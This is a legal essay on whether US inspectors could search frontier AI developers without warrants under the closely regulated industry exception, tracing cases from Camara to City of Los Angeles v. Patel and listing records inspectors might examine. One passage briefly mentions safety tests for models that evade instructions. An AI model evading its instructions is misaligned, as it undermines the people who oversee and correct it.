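# Warrantless Inspection of Frontier AI Developers and the Closely Regulated Industry Exception

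## Warrants, business inspections and what an AI inspection would examine

Government officials in the United States inspect many kinds of business to check that they follow safety rules, tax rules or licence conditions. Lawyers call these inspections administrative searches because the officials are checking regulatory compliance, not investigating a particular crime. An owner who objects can normally insist that a judge or other neutral official review the demand first. Courts have made an exception for a few "closely regulated" industries, whose owners must let inspectors in without a warrant and often without notice. According to Justia's online commentary on the Constitution, *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*, the Supreme Court has recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

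Frontier developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, are not on that list. A legislature that wanted government inspectors inside these companies would have to either require warrants or persuade the courts that AI development is a closely regulated industry, like mining or gun dealing. The law governing that choice grew out of disputes over inspections of a San Francisco apartment and a Seattle warehouse.

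### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people in their "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. It also sets the terms on which a judge may issue a warrant, the written permission for a search. According to the textbook chapter *Fourth Amendment*, officers must present sworn evidence that amounts to probable cause, and the warrant must specify the place they may search and the things they may look for. The judge or magistrate who issues it must also be independent of law enforcement.

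Judges created the probable cause standard. Justia's *Probable Cause* explains that neither the Fourth Amendment nor the relevant federal statutes define it, and that the Supreme Court usually describes it as a "fair probability" that officers will find contraband or evidence of a crime in a particular place. This requires much less than proof of guilt, but it does limit the search to one place and one suspicion. Most of the legal difficulty over inspections arises because an inspector on a routine visit has no such suspicion.

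Commercial searches were among the grievances behind the Fourth Amendment. British customs officers in the American colonies carried writs of assistance, standing authorisations that let them search wherever they chose without any information about a specific place, and merchants were among those who suffered. The Buckeye Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, recounts this history in a court brief opposing warrantless inspections of a dog-training business. The brief also argues that modern inspection powers repeat the abuse, which is a much more contested claim.

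The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Bradley J. Jacobsen and Donna Marie Jacobsen* that a "search" happens when someone infringes an expectation of privacy that society is prepared to consider reasonable. The less privacy a business can reasonably expect, the weaker its Fourth Amendment protection, and the closely regulated exception rests on that idea. Under the same decision, the Amendment restricts only the government, not a private person who searches without acting as the government's agent and without any official's participation or knowledge. It therefore does not restrict a private auditor whom a developer hires, or a customer who demands access as a term of a contract, at least until the government gets involved. The Supreme Court also enforces the Amendment against the states, so an inspector under a state AI law would face the same rules as a federal one. These rules are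 United States law, and other countries draw the line differently.

### The default rule for inspections

The Supreme Court set the default rule for administrative searches in two cases decided on 5 June 1967. In *Camara v. Municipal Court of the City and County of San Francisco* (1967), the city had prosecuted a tenant who three times refused to let housing inspectors into his rooms without a warrant. The Court held that he had a right to insist on one. It reasoned that an occupant facing an inspector at the door cannot tell whether the housing code requires an inspection of his premises, how far the inspector may go, or whether the inspector has any authority, and can find out only by refusing and risking a conviction. *See v. City of Seattle* (1967) applied the same rule to a locked commercial warehouse whose operator had turned away a fire inspector. By default, then, officials may enter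 the non-public parts of a business if the owner consents. Otherwise they need a warrant or, when demanding records, a procedure that lets the owner contest the demand first.

An administrative warrant is easier to get than a criminal one. The Supreme Court rejected the San Francisco tenant's argument that a magistrate should issue a warrant only on evidence that his own rooms broke the code. The city needed only to have reasonable standards for choosing what to inspect and to show that the building met them. Those standards could be based on the time since the last visit, the type of building or the condition of the neighbourhood. Justia's commentary notes that the Court later approved warrants for workplace safety inspectors who showed that the business had been chosen under a general administrative plan. Under the same approach, an agency overseeing AI might tell a magistrate that it plans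 to visit every developer above a certain size each year and that one company is due for its visit, without alleging that the company had done anything wrong.

Justice Clark, dissenting for three members of the Court, thought such warrants worthless because magistrates would rubber-stamp them. He also doubted that most owners would consent once they had a right to refuse. In Portland, Oregon, which ran a voluntary programme, householders had turned inspectors away in 2,540 of 16,171 calls, about one in six. In San Francisco, where the ordinance compelled entry, there had been fewer than ten refusals in a year. Those figures concern homes and are weak evidence of how a few large companies with legal departments would behave. His objection to rubber-stamping is more relevant to AI developers, because if a magistrate checks only that the agency followed its own plan, the warrant protects a company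 only as well as the plan does.

The second safeguard is precompliance review, which does not require a judge's approval in advance. A person who receives an inspection demand gets a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review it before facing any penalty for refusing. The Supreme Court had already used this idea in the warehouse case, drawing on the law of administrative subpoenas, the written orders agencies use to demand a company's records. A subpoena must be limited in scope, relevant in purpose and specific about the records covered, and the company can challenge it in court before it is penalized for non-compliance.

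The Court turned this into a general requirement for administrative searches in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, a 2015 case about police access to hotel guest registers. In *Opinion analysis*, a SCOTUSblog commentary published the day of the decision, Rory Little stressed how light the burden is. A simple subpoena will usually be enough, with an administrative law judge available if someone objects, and an officer who suspects tampering can guard the records until the hearing. Little also noted that the justices treated compelled inspection of business records as a search without arguing the point. That may matter more for AI companies than the rules on entry, since most of what an inspector would want from them is some kind of record.

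The 1967 decisions still allow prompt entry without a warrant in emergencies. The Supreme Court also said that it was not questioning licensing programmes that require an inspection before a business opens or a product goes on sale, although these could still be challenged case by case. A law that required an inspection before a new model could be released would look more like one of those programmes than like the Seattle fire inspector's visit.

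Under the closely regulated industry exception, a business owner has no right to demand a warrant or to have a hearing before being penalized for refusing an inspection. The inspection law must still meet the three conditions of the Burger test, named after a 1987 case about a junkyard. One condition is that the law itself must limit what inspectors can do.

### Announced, unannounced with a warrant, unannounced without one

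People who propose "surprise inspections" of AI developers often confuse the lack of notice with the lack of a warrant. In an announced inspection, the agency names a date, so the company can prepare, bring in its lawyers and object beforehand. If the company refuses entry, the agency goes to a magistrate. But a statute that gave a week's notice and then punished refusal, with no chance of review in between, would still be vulnerable to challenge under the default rule.

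An agency can obtain a warrant and still inspect without notice. It applies to a magistrate without telling the company (an ex parte application), and the company learns of the visit when the inspectors arrive with the warrant. In 1967 the Supreme Court expected housing inspectors to seek warrants only after an occupant had refused them entry, unless there was a complaint or some other good reason for immediate entry. For businesses, the Court declined to decide whether an agency must wait for a refusal, observing that surprise may often be crucial to a routine inspection.

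In an unannounced inspection without a warrant, the inspectors' only authority is the statute, and the company must admit them or face the penalty. Outside emergencies, this is the power that would require the closely regulated industry exception.

### What inspectors would look at

The things worth inspecting at a frontier developer are mostly digital, and several of them exist nowhere else. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. Because the paper is about arms control between states, its analysis does not depend on the Fourth Amendment, but two of the methods, inspections of data centres and inspections of developers, are close to what a domestic agency would do.

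A visit to a developer's offices would feel the most like an ordinary regulatory inspection. Wasil and colleagues describe inspectors interviewing employees, auditing documents and possibly reviewing code. Interviews could reveal warnings that never reached a formal report. But the desks and servers also hold trade secrets, legal advice and private messages, none of which a safety inspector needs.

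**Data centres.** Data centres house the specialised chips on which developers train and run their models. An inspector walking through one could see how many chips there are, what type they are and how well the site is guarded, but would learn very little about what the chips are computing. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to find that out. Many developers also rent capacity from cloud companies, which complicates the law because the inspector may be asking to enter premises that belong to someone other than the developer.

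**Compute logs.** A compute log records which chips worked on which job and for how long. From it an inspector can estimate the size of a training run, the long computation that produces a model. The size matters because several laws and bills apply only to models above 10^26 computing operations. The estimate is a multiplication:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds

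A hypothetical run on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and achieving 40 per cent of that, would perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations in 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds), just over the 10^26 threshold. If the log showed 55 days, the total would be about 0.95 × 10^26, just under the threshold, so small errors or edits in a log could decide whether a law applies. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking against a site's energy use, converted into an approximate count of operations, though they concede that this method may catch only large violations. Satellites can also detect the heat of a large data centre. Both checks can be done without entering the site.

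An AI inspection could examine the records of training runs, in which a program feeds the model enormous amounts of data and adjusts the model little by little. The company keeps the code, the settings, lists of the data, copies of the model saved along the way, and the engineers' notes on what went wrong. Inspectors could use these records to find out whether a run used forbidden data or methods, whether it had the required approval, and whether the staff saw something alarming and continued anyway. A competitor that obtained the records would have most of what it needed to reproduce the model.

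**Safety-test results.** Developers test their models, including unreleased ones, for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and for unintended behaviour, such as evading instructions. An inspector could compare the results with what the company told regulators or customers. The raw transcripts matter because a summary can omit tests that went badly.

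**Stored model weights.** Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what a model does. A large model has a vast number of them, stored in files like any other data. Reading them tells a person almost nothing, but comparing them with an earlier copy can show whether the model on sale is the one the company tested, and checking who has had access can show whether the files are secure. Weights are also the asset a thief would most want, because someone who has them and enough chips can run the model without its maker. An inspection that copied them would therefore create another opportunity for theft.

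**The running model.** Inspectors could also test the model itself by giving it questions and tasks. Anyone can do that with a public product, but the version inside the company may be newer, or may lack the filters that make the public version refuse dangerous requests. Testing that version could show what the model can do without restrictions. This takes far more time, computing power and expert staff than a fire inspection of a warehouse.

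## How the Supreme Court built the exception, 1970 to 1987

When the Supreme Court required warrants for housing and fire inspections in 1967, it left open how the rule would apply to government-licensed businesses. Over the next twenty years, it answered that question by developing the closely regulated industry exception in five cases, which involved a caterer, a pawnbroker, a plumbing firm, a quarry and a junkyard. The justices gave two reasons for the exception, which usually support the same result but can conflict when the government starts to regulate an existing business.

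### Liquor and guns

The exception begins with the Supreme Court's *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970). Colonnade was a New York caterer with a licence to serve alcohol and a federal liquor dealer's tax stamp. A federal tax agent attended a party there as a guest and noticed a possible breach of the excise tax law. When agents came back during another party, they searched the cellar without the manager's consent and asked him to open a locked liquor storeroom. He said only the company's president, Rozzo, could do that. Rozzo arrived and asked whether they had a warrant. The agents told him they did not need one, and when he refused to open the storeroom, an agent broke the lock. According to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, they took away 53 bottles and two funnels. They apparently suspected the caterer of refilling bottles, which federal law forbade.

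Congress had given Treasury officials the right to enter a liquor dealer's premises during business hours, including storage areas, and to inspect the records and stock. A dealer who refused had to forfeit $500. The government defended the search by arguing that judges should not find such searches unreasonable if the people who adopted the Fourth Amendment had not. It cited an English law of 1660 that let commissioners enter brewing houses on demand, a similar Massachusetts law of 1692, and a law Congress passed in 1791, the year the Amendment took effect, that gave officers broad powers to inspect distilleries without a warrant.

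Justice Douglas, writing for the majority, accepted most of this. He wrote that Congress had "broad power" to design inspections of the liquor trade, and that the warrant rule from the Seattle warehouse case did not apply to it. The government still lost. Congress had chosen to punish refusal with a fine and had not authorised forced entry, so agents could not break in without a warrant. Three justices dissented. Chief Justice Burger (no relation to the Burger of the junkyard case) thought a dealer hiding a large illegal stock would readily pay the $500 fine, which was the price of four or five cases of spirits. By his reasoning, if an inspection law does not allow forced entry, its penalty for refusal has to be worse for the owner than the inspection would be.

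Two years later, in *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Court extended the exception to gun dealers. A city policeman and a Treasury agent visited a pawnshop whose operator held a federal licence to sell sporting weapons. The agent looked at the books and asked to see a locked gun storeroom. The pawnbroker asked if he had a warrant. The agent said he did not, but that the Gun Control Act of 1968 authorised the inspection, and handed him the relevant section. "Well, that's what it says so I guess it's okay," the pawnbroker replied, and unlocked the door. The agent found two sawed-off rifles that the licence did not cover, and the pawnbroker was later convicted of dealing in such weapons without paying a special tax of $200 a year.

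An appeals court reversed the conviction, holding that the statute was unconstitutional and that the pawnbroker had not really consented. The Supreme Court restored it by eight votes to one. Justice White agreed that the pawnbroker had not freely consented but thought this irrelevant. He compared the pawnbroker to a householder who opens the door to officers with a warrant. Both submit to lawful authority, which in this case came from a statute instead of a judge. White added that the inspection system had to be "carefully limited in time, place, and scope", a phrase that later became part of the Burger test.

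White conceded that federal regulation of guns was less deeply rooted than regulation of liquor, so he could not rely on history as Douglas had. He gave two other reasons for allowing inspections without a warrant. First, inspections would not work without surprise. Building-code violations, like those at issue in the Seattle case, are hard to hide or fix quickly, so requiring a warrant does little to hinder inspectors. Guns are easier to move, and White thought that "unannounced, even frequent, inspections are essential" if dealers were to take them seriously. Second, the dealer knew he would be subject to inspection when he chose a heavily regulated business and accepted a licence. Every year the government also sent him an updated set of the rules, including the limits on what an inspector could do.

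Douglas dissented. The gun statute was almost identical to the liquor statute in *Colonnade*, and he thought a search over the owner's objection was forcible even if no one broke a lock. Together, the two decisions gave owners odd incentives, because a dealer who refused entry risked a penalty but kept the agents out, while one who let them in had no grounds to complain afterwards.

### Workplace safety and the limits of the exception

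The government next tried to apply the same reasoning to nearly every employer in the country. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 allowed Labor Department inspectors to enter any workplace at reasonable times to look for hazards, and did not require a warrant. On 11 September 1975 an inspector came to Barlow's, Inc., an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The company's president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had, and the company had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow then asked for a warrant and, when the inspector had none, kept him out of the area where the employees worked. The department obtained a court order, but Barlow refused entry again and sued.

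In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) the Court ruled for Barlow by five votes to three, with Justice Brennan not taking part. White wrote this opinion too, and he described the liquor and gun cases as "responses to relatively unique circumstances". Those trades differed from ordinary business because they had "a long tradition of close government supervision", which anyone entering them must already know about. A person who opens a gun shop has therefore in effect agreed to the regulation that comes with it. White wrote that the owner of a plumbing firm consents to searches only in "the most fictional sense" by doing business across state lines.

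The Labor Department also cited a 1936 law on wages and hours for government contractors as evidence that all interstate business had long been under federal supervision. White found this quite unconvincing. The department further argued that an employer who lets staff into a work area gives up some of his privacy there. White agreed that employees could report what they saw, but held that this gave inspectors no right to enter without a warrant. By the same reasoning, an engineer at an AI company could report a safety problem without giving the government that right.

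The department's main argument was that a warrant requirement would remove the element of surprise, since an owner could turn an inspector away and correct small hazards while the inspector went for a warrant. White answered that most owners would probably consent, and that an inspector could get an ex parte warrant and return without notice. He also pointed out that the department's own regulations told inspectors to stop when an owner refused and to refer the matter to their superiors, so the department had evidently accepted some delay.

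White was more concerned about who chose the targets. Without warrants, he wrote, officials in the field would have "almost unbridled discretion" over when and whom to search. Even the department's application for a court order against Barlow had not explained why its inspection programme covered his company. In a footnote, White added that defining the scope of a search carefully was "particularly important where documents are involved". He rejected the department's claim that inspectors could read, without a warrant, any records directly related to an inspection.

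Justice Stevens dissented, joined by Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist. He did not see why the age of a regulatory programme should matter, since Congress's idea of what is urgent can change, and the Court had upheld gun inspections under a statute that was then four years old. He also rejected the majority's reliance on consent, which he called "fictional in both contexts", because gun dealers submit to inspection when a statute requires it, just as plumbers would. I think most readers would agree that he has the better of this argument, but the majority's view was the law for the next three years.

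### Mines and quarries

The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 was much narrower than the workplace law. Congress aimed it at one dangerous industry, fixed how often inspectors had to visit, and barred anyone from warning a mine in advance. In July 1978 an inspector went to the Waukesha Lime and Stone Company's quarries to check whether it had corrected 25 violations found on an earlier visit. After about an hour the company's president, Douglas Dewey, stopped the inspection and demanded a warrant. An administrative law judge upheld a $1,000 penalty, and the Secretary of Labor sued to prevent further refusals. The trial court sided with the company because quarries had come under federal safety regulation only in 1966 and so lacked the long tradition that White had described in *Barlow's*.

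The Supreme Court reversed in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), again by eight votes to one, with Justice Marshall writing for seven. Marshall held that the decisive factor was "the pervasiveness and regularity of the federal regulation". He wrote that the regulation's age would often be important, but that if age were the only criterion, even a new industry as hazardous as nuclear power could never face warrantless inspection. The regulation had to be comprehensive and definite enough that an owner "cannot help but be aware" of periodic inspections for specific purposes. This standard is easier to meet than consent, because an owner can be aware of a law that he never agreed to and that Congress passed after he opened his business.

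Marshall deferred to Congress on the need for surprise inspections, since a Senate committee had referred to the "notorious ease" with which mine operators could hide hazards if they had warning. Three years earlier the Court had declined to defer on much the same question about workplaces. Marshall distinguished the two laws mainly by how much they left to the inspectors. Mine operators knew what to expect because the mine law had a fixed inspection schedule and published standards, both of which he found lacking in the workplace law.

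Marshall's reasoning on surprise is the weaker part of the opinion. If an operator turned an inspector away, the mine law forbade forced entry, and the Secretary had to seek an injunction in federal court. That would probably give the operator as much time to fix or hide violations as a warrant application would. Marshall counted this procedure in the law's favour because the operator could use the hearing to raise special privacy concerns. In an earlier mining case, an appeals court had ordered inspectors to keep a company's trade secrets confidential.

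Justice Stewart dissented. He had voted against the warrant rule in 1967 but accepted it as settled law, and he thought the majority was evading it. He argued that under *Barlow's*, owners consent to inspection by entering a long-regulated trade, but they cannot have consented to restrictions imposed after they went into business. He saw no basis for the fear that a warrant requirement would tip off quarry operators, because inspectors could get warrants ex parte. Under the majority's rule, he warned, Congress could "define any industry as dangerous, regulate it substantially" and send in inspectors without warrants.

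Rehnquist agreed with the result but not the reasoning. Congress had regulated drug crime for longer than mining, he wrote, but the Court would surely strike down a law allowing unannounced, warrantless searches of suspected drug premises. He voted to uphold the quarry inspection only because the quarry was largely visible from outside. Stevens joined Marshall's opinion and remarked that its reasoning was closer to his dissent in *Barlow's* than to the majority opinion there.

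### The Brooklyn junkyard

Joseph Burger dismantled cars and sold the parts from a fenced open lot in Brooklyn. At about noon on 17 November 1982, five plainclothes officers from the New York police department's Auto Crimes Division entered and asked for his licence and his "police book", the record of vehicles and parts that state law required dismantlers to keep. He had neither. The officers announced an inspection and Burger did not object. They copied identification numbers from several vehicles and parts, checked them against a police computer and found that some of the items were stolen. Prosecutors charged him with five counts of possessing stolen property and one of operating without registration. Nobody established why the officers had picked his yard that day, though the division inspected five to ten such businesses daily, apparently from a list that detectives had compiled.

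The state statute required a dismantler to produce his records and allow an inspection whenever a police officer or motor vehicle official asked during business hours. Refusal was a misdemeanour. The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, struck down the provision, and the Supreme Court reversed six to three in *New York v. Burger* (1987). Justice Blackmun, who had dissented in *Barlow's*, wrote the opinion.

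Blackmun first had to show that dismantling was a closely regulated business. He relied on the requirements to register, pay a fee, keep the police book and display a registration number, and on the criminal and civil penalties for breaking these rules. Many other states had similar laws. New York's legislature had passed its law only in 1973 and added the inspection power in 1979, but Blackmun treated car dismantling as a new branch of the junk trade, which the city had regulated for at least 140 years. The American Civil Liberties Union argued that a few pages of rules could not amount to close regulation. Blackmun replied that the number of pages was a factor, but the question was whether an owner would know to expect inspections.

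Even in a closely regulated business, he went on, a warrantless inspection is reasonable only if it meets three conditions:

1. The government must have a "substantial" interest behind the regulatory scheme under which the inspection takes place.
2. Warrantless inspections must be "necessary to further [the] regulatory scheme".
3. Inspections under the programme must be predictable and regular enough to serve as "a constitutionally adequate substitute" for a warrant.

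The third condition has two parts, which match a warrant's two functions. The statute must make clear to the owner that the search is lawful and has a defined scope, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion by limiting the time, place and scope of their searches.

Blackmun found the first condition easy to meet. Thieves stole more than 130,000 cars in New York in 1976, at a cost of over $225 million, and junkyards were a major market for the parts. On the second, he reasoned that stolen cars and parts pass quickly through a junkyard, so officers could catch them only through frequent, unannounced visits. He cited no evidence that officers with warrants had been missing them, and he did not discuss ex parte warrants, although the Court had relied on them in *Barlow's*.

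On the third condition, Blackmun noted that a dismantler could learn from the statute what could be inspected and by whom. Officers could inspect only vehicle dismantlers and related businesses, only during business hours, and could examine only the records and the vehicles and parts those records had to cover. The statute set no limit on the number of visits, which Burger's lawyers called a fatal defect. Blackmun called it one factor among several, and noted that the gun law in *Biswell* had set no fixed number either. He also wrote that dismantlers knew inspections would happen "on a regular basis", but the statute contained no schedule, which makes the junkyard law look much looser than the mine law.

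### Inspections that look for crime

New York's Court of Appeals had struck the law down because it thought the administrative scheme was a cover for police work. Officers checking a dismantler's compliance would compare his police book with the cars in his yard, but the law let them search even when he had no book to compare. The state judges reasoned that the only purpose of such a search was to find stolen property. That is a criminal investigation, which ordinarily requires probable cause.

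Blackmun answered that a state may attack the same problem with both criminal penalties and rules for running a business. The gun law in *Biswell* was also meant to prevent violent crime, but its immediate aim was to keep guns moving through traceable channels. New York's law aimed to keep car thieves out of the dismantling trade and to make parts traceable, and examining the stock served both aims even when the dealer had no book. If a missing book ended the inspection, a dishonest dealer could escape by not keeping one, while an honest dealer would face the more thorough search. An inspection remained lawful even if an officer happened to find evidence of another crime. Police officers could carry out the inspections, since many states could not afford a specialised agency for every set of rules.

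Brennan dissented, joined by Marshall and, except on the question of criminal purpose, by Justice O'Connor. He accepted that some industries are closely regulated but denied that this was one of them. A dismantler had to register, pay a fee, display his registration, keep a record book and admit inspectors. Brennan argued that the inspections could not count as evidence of close regulation, because using the search power to justify the search power would be "obvious bootstrapping". The other requirements were ordinary licensing rules, and New York City imposed similar and often stricter ones on bowling alleys, laundries, locksmiths, coffeehouses and sightseeing guides. No rule governed the condition of a dismantler's premises, his hours or his equipment, whereas the mine regulations were extensive. Brennan concluded that if Burger's yard was closely regulated, few businesses were not, and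 that the Court had in effect overruled the Seattle warehouse case.

Brennan also thought the statute's limits on police discretion were "patently insufficient" to replace a warrant. Finally, he charged that the majority had treated a search for evidence "of only criminal wrongdoing" as administrative. The facts partly support this charge. Five officers from a car-crime squad searched the yard just after its owner told them he had neither the required licence nor a record book, and the state prosecuted him for possessing stolen goods. Blackmun's reply about dishonest dealers explains why the state needed to examine the stock, but not why the officers could not have sought a warrant after that admission.

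Like *Burger*, *Illinois v. Krull* (1987) made such searches easier to use in court. The Court allowed prosecutors to use evidence that police had gathered in reasonable reliance on an inspection statute that a court later found unconstitutional. *Junking Fourth Amendment*, a comment on the two decisions, criticised them for expanding the exception at the expense of privacy in business premises. Together, the decisions mean that striking down an inspection law does not necessarily help the first company searched under it.

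State constitutions can be stricter than the federal one. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's Court of Appeals rejected the closely regulated industry exception under the state constitution. A New York law that sent state inspectors into AI companies without warrants would therefore have to survive a challenge under the state constitution even if it passed the federal test.

### Notice and necessity

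The opinions rest on two justifications, notice and necessity. The notice justification is that someone who enters a trade knowing that officials inspect it can expect less privacy. The necessity justification is that the inspection scheme cannot work if owners have time to hide their violations. Establishing one of these does not establish the other.

*Colonnade* does not develop either notice or necessity as a rationale, because Douglas relied on the history of liquor laws to show what the founding generation considered reasonable. White relied on both in *Biswell*. In *Barlow's* he relied on notice, in the strong form of implied consent, and rejected on the facts the government's argument that it needed surprise inspections. Marshall's opinion in *Dewey* relies more on necessity and requires only that owners be aware of inspections, not that they consent to them. Blackmun's opinion in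 *Burger* requires both notice and necessity. Notice supports the finding that a business is closely regulated and half of the third condition, while necessity is the second condition.

Necessity and notice lead to different answers for a quarry owner who opened in 1950, sixteen years before federal safety regulation reached quarries. Necessity favours a search without a warrant, because he can hide hazards as easily as any other owner. But if notice means consent, it weighs against the search, because there was no federal inspection regime to consent to when he opened. The Court could reach its result in *Dewey* only by asking whether such an owner knows about the inspections now.

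That change made the notice requirement much easier to satisfy, since a legislature can make existing owners aware of inspections by passing a detailed law. Stewart called the limit "meaningless" for this reason. The large AI developers are in roughly the same position as the 1950 quarry owner, because they were training models before any legislature regulated the work. They could insist on a warrant indefinitely under Stewart's reading, but under Marshall's they could lose that right once the regulation became thorough enough.

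Owners can also have notice of inspections when inspectors have no need for surprise. Suppose that a state has licensed and inspected a certain kind of warehouse for a century, so every owner knows that inspectors will come, and that the only violations worth finding are structural, such as weak floors or missing exits. Nobody can rebuild a floor overnight, and White conceded in *Biswell* that a warrant does little harm to inspections of that kind. Under the Burger test the state would need a warrant, however long it had regulated the trade.

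## City of Los Angeles v. Patel and the dispute over what counts as closely regulated

The Supreme Court next considered the closely regulated exception 28 years after the junkyard case, in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), and refused by five votes to four to apply it to hotels. The majority and the main dissent disagreed about nearly every part of the test, including whether an industry must be dangerous to qualify, a question that still divides federal appeals courts.

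### The hotel registers

Los Angeles required hotel operators to record each guest's name and address, the size of the party, the make and number plate of any car, the dates of the stay, the room, the price and the method of payment. Guests who paid cash, arrived without a reservation or took a room for less than 12 hours also had to show photo identification. Operators had to keep these records for 90 days at or beside the reception desk and show them to "any officer" of the city's police who asked. The ordinance required officers to avoid disrupting the business where possible, but it did not require a reason for a visit or limit the number of visits. Refusing was a misdemeanour punishable by up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

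A group of motel operators and a lodging association sued in 2003, bringing a facial challenge, which attacks a law itself and not any particular use of it. The trial court ruled for the city because it thought the operators could not reasonably expect privacy in their guest registers. A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed. A larger panel of the court then reheard the case and reversed by seven votes to four, reasoning that the registers were the hotels' private property and that an owner may stop others from prying into them. Little mentions an accusation that the police had used the inspections to harass motels owned by Indian-Americans. The Supreme Court did not rule on the officers' motives. It assumed that the city's purpose was to make hotels keep proper records, which would deter criminals from staying there.

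Justice Sotomayor's majority opinion, joined by Justices Kennedy, Ginsburg, Breyer and Kagan, held the ordinance invalid because it gave operators no opportunity for precompliance review. Police could arrest an operator on the spot for refusing a search. Even if officers had searched a hotel ten times a day for three months and found nothing wrong, she wrote, its operator could refuse the next search only "at his or her own peril". To show that agencies can operate with such review, she cited a 2002 Justice Department report that counted about 335 administrative subpoena powers in the federal executive branch. The Court left the duty to keep registers in place, and officers could still read them with the operator's consent, in an emergency or with a warrant, including one obtained ex parte.

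The city had also argued that nobody could win a facial challenge to a search law, because some searches under it, such as those in emergencies, would always be lawful. Sotomayor answered that these searches do not depend on the law. An officer with a warrant may search whether or not the ordinance exists, so the challenge concerns only searches that the ordinance itself authorizes. She cited *Krull* to show that a person subject to such a law may sue to block it. *Krull* also limits what a company can gain by waiting until after a search, so a company that doubts an inspection law is valid has good reason to challenge it early.

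### Why hotels did not qualify

The city's main defence was that hotels were closely regulated, so the more lenient Burger test applied. Sotomayor replied that the Court had identified only four such industries in 45 years (liquor, guns, mines and junkyards), and that merely listing them refuted the comparison with hotels. She wrote that those industries each posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare", while nothing inherent in running a hotel did. In a footnote she conceded that criminals use hotels, but said the same of practically all commercial premises.

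Junkyards do not fit this account well. Blackmun's worry in *Burger* was that thieves sold stolen parts through junkyards, not that taking a car apart was hazardous. Sotomayor quoted his remark that junkyards were the major market for stolen vehicles and parts, so she must have meant something wider than physical danger. But a wider meaning brings hotels closer to counting as closely regulated, since traffickers and drug dealers use them too. The best defence of her distinction rests on proportion, because a trade that provides the main outlet for a crime differs from one in which some customers commit crimes.

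Her next reason was that most of the rules governing hotels were ordinary. Hotels had to hold a licence, collect taxes, post their rates and meet some sanitary standards, but every business in Los Angeles needs a licence. A few rules applied only to hotels, such as the duty to change the sheets between guests. Sotomayor thought these fell far short of a comprehensive scheme that would lead owners to expect inspections, and she compared them to the wage and hour rules that the Court had found insufficient in *Barlow's*. If rules like these were enough, she reasoned, almost any business would qualify, and a narrow exception would "swallow the rule".

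The city also claimed a centuries-old tradition of searching hotels without warrants. Sotomayor replied that most of its evidence concerned innkeepers' obligation to lodge any traveller who could pay, which did not give officials a right to search the inn. Some hotels had once left their registers open for anyone to read, but they did so by choice, and those registers did not contain credit card and driver's licence numbers.

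Sotomayor also wrote that the city "wisely refrains" from arguing that the inspection ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated. That argument would have been the bootstrapping Brennan complained of in his *Burger* dissent. The Supreme Court did not overrule *Burger*, but on this point the *Patel* majority's method is much closer to Brennan's dissent than to the *Burger* majority opinion.

Sotomayor added that the ordinance would fail the Burger test even if hotels were closely regulated. She assumed that the city's interest was substantial, but she concluded that warrantless inspections were unnecessary because officers could make surprise visits with ex parte warrants. She also found that nothing in the ordinance limited an officer's choice of which hotels to search or when.

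### Scalia's and Alito's dissents

Justice Scalia, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, thought that hotels plainly qualified as closely regulated. He argued that the exception rested on what people entering a trade should expect and had "nothing to do with the risk of harm", noting that catering companies and junkyards are hardly dangerous in themselves. He judged those expectations by how long and how thoroughly the government had regulated the trade, and whether other jurisdictions did the same.

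Justice Scalia had better historical evidence than the majority acknowledged. A 1788 Massachusetts code allowed local officers called tithingmen to search public houses of entertainment every Sabbath without a warrant. Justice Sotomayor's majority opinion described the dissent's history as mainly evidence about public accommodations and did not discuss that law. The omission is a real gap in her opinion, although a power to search taverns on Sundays is weak support for letting any police officer read a hotel's guest list on any day.

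Scalia also listed many more hotel rules than the majority did, including rules on laundering towels and sealing drinking glasses in protective bags. City officials could enter hotels to check the occupancy tax, and state officials could inspect them for hygiene. The city had pointed to more than 100 similar register laws, and municipalities in at least 41 states had them. Scalia concluded that hotels were regulated substantially more comprehensively than the junkyard in *Burger*. The majority never really answered this comparison, and even if Sotomayor's view of hotels is right, it is difficult to reconcile with the ruling against Burger.

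In dissent, Justice Scalia also answered Justice Sotomayor's point that the Court had identified only four closely regulated industries. He replied that the justices choose their cases, and that since 1970 they had found only one industry, in *Barlow's*, that was not closely regulated. Lower courts, which cannot choose their cases, had found many that were, including pharmacies, massage parlours, commercial fishing, day-care centres, nursing homes, jewellers, barbershops and rabbit dealers.

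Scalia and the majority disagreed more sharply over necessity. Scalia feared that a motel operator who worked with criminals would demand a hearing to gain time to fill in a false register, and he cited motel owners in San Diego whom prosecutors had charged with helping a street gang prostitute underage girls. He called the majority's suggestion that police could guard a register until the hearing "equal parts 1984 and Alice in Wonderland", because taking the book away intrudes more than reading it. He is probably right about a paper register at a small motel. But review is meant to protect an operator from an officer who comes too often or for a bad reason, and even a quick look can be part of that harassment.

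Scalia's more serious objection was that the Court had allowed warrantless inspections in all four of the earlier industries even though police could have used ex parte warrants. If the availability of an ex parte warrant now defeats necessity, he wrote, *Patel* "implicitly overrules that entire line of cases". Sotomayor's majority opinion relied on *Barlow's* for its point about ex parte warrants, but *Barlow's* concerned ordinary workplaces outside the exception, and she did not explain how the earlier cases survived. One possible explanation is that a legislature's finding about concealment, like the one Congress made about mines, justifies more than a general worry that people falsify records does.

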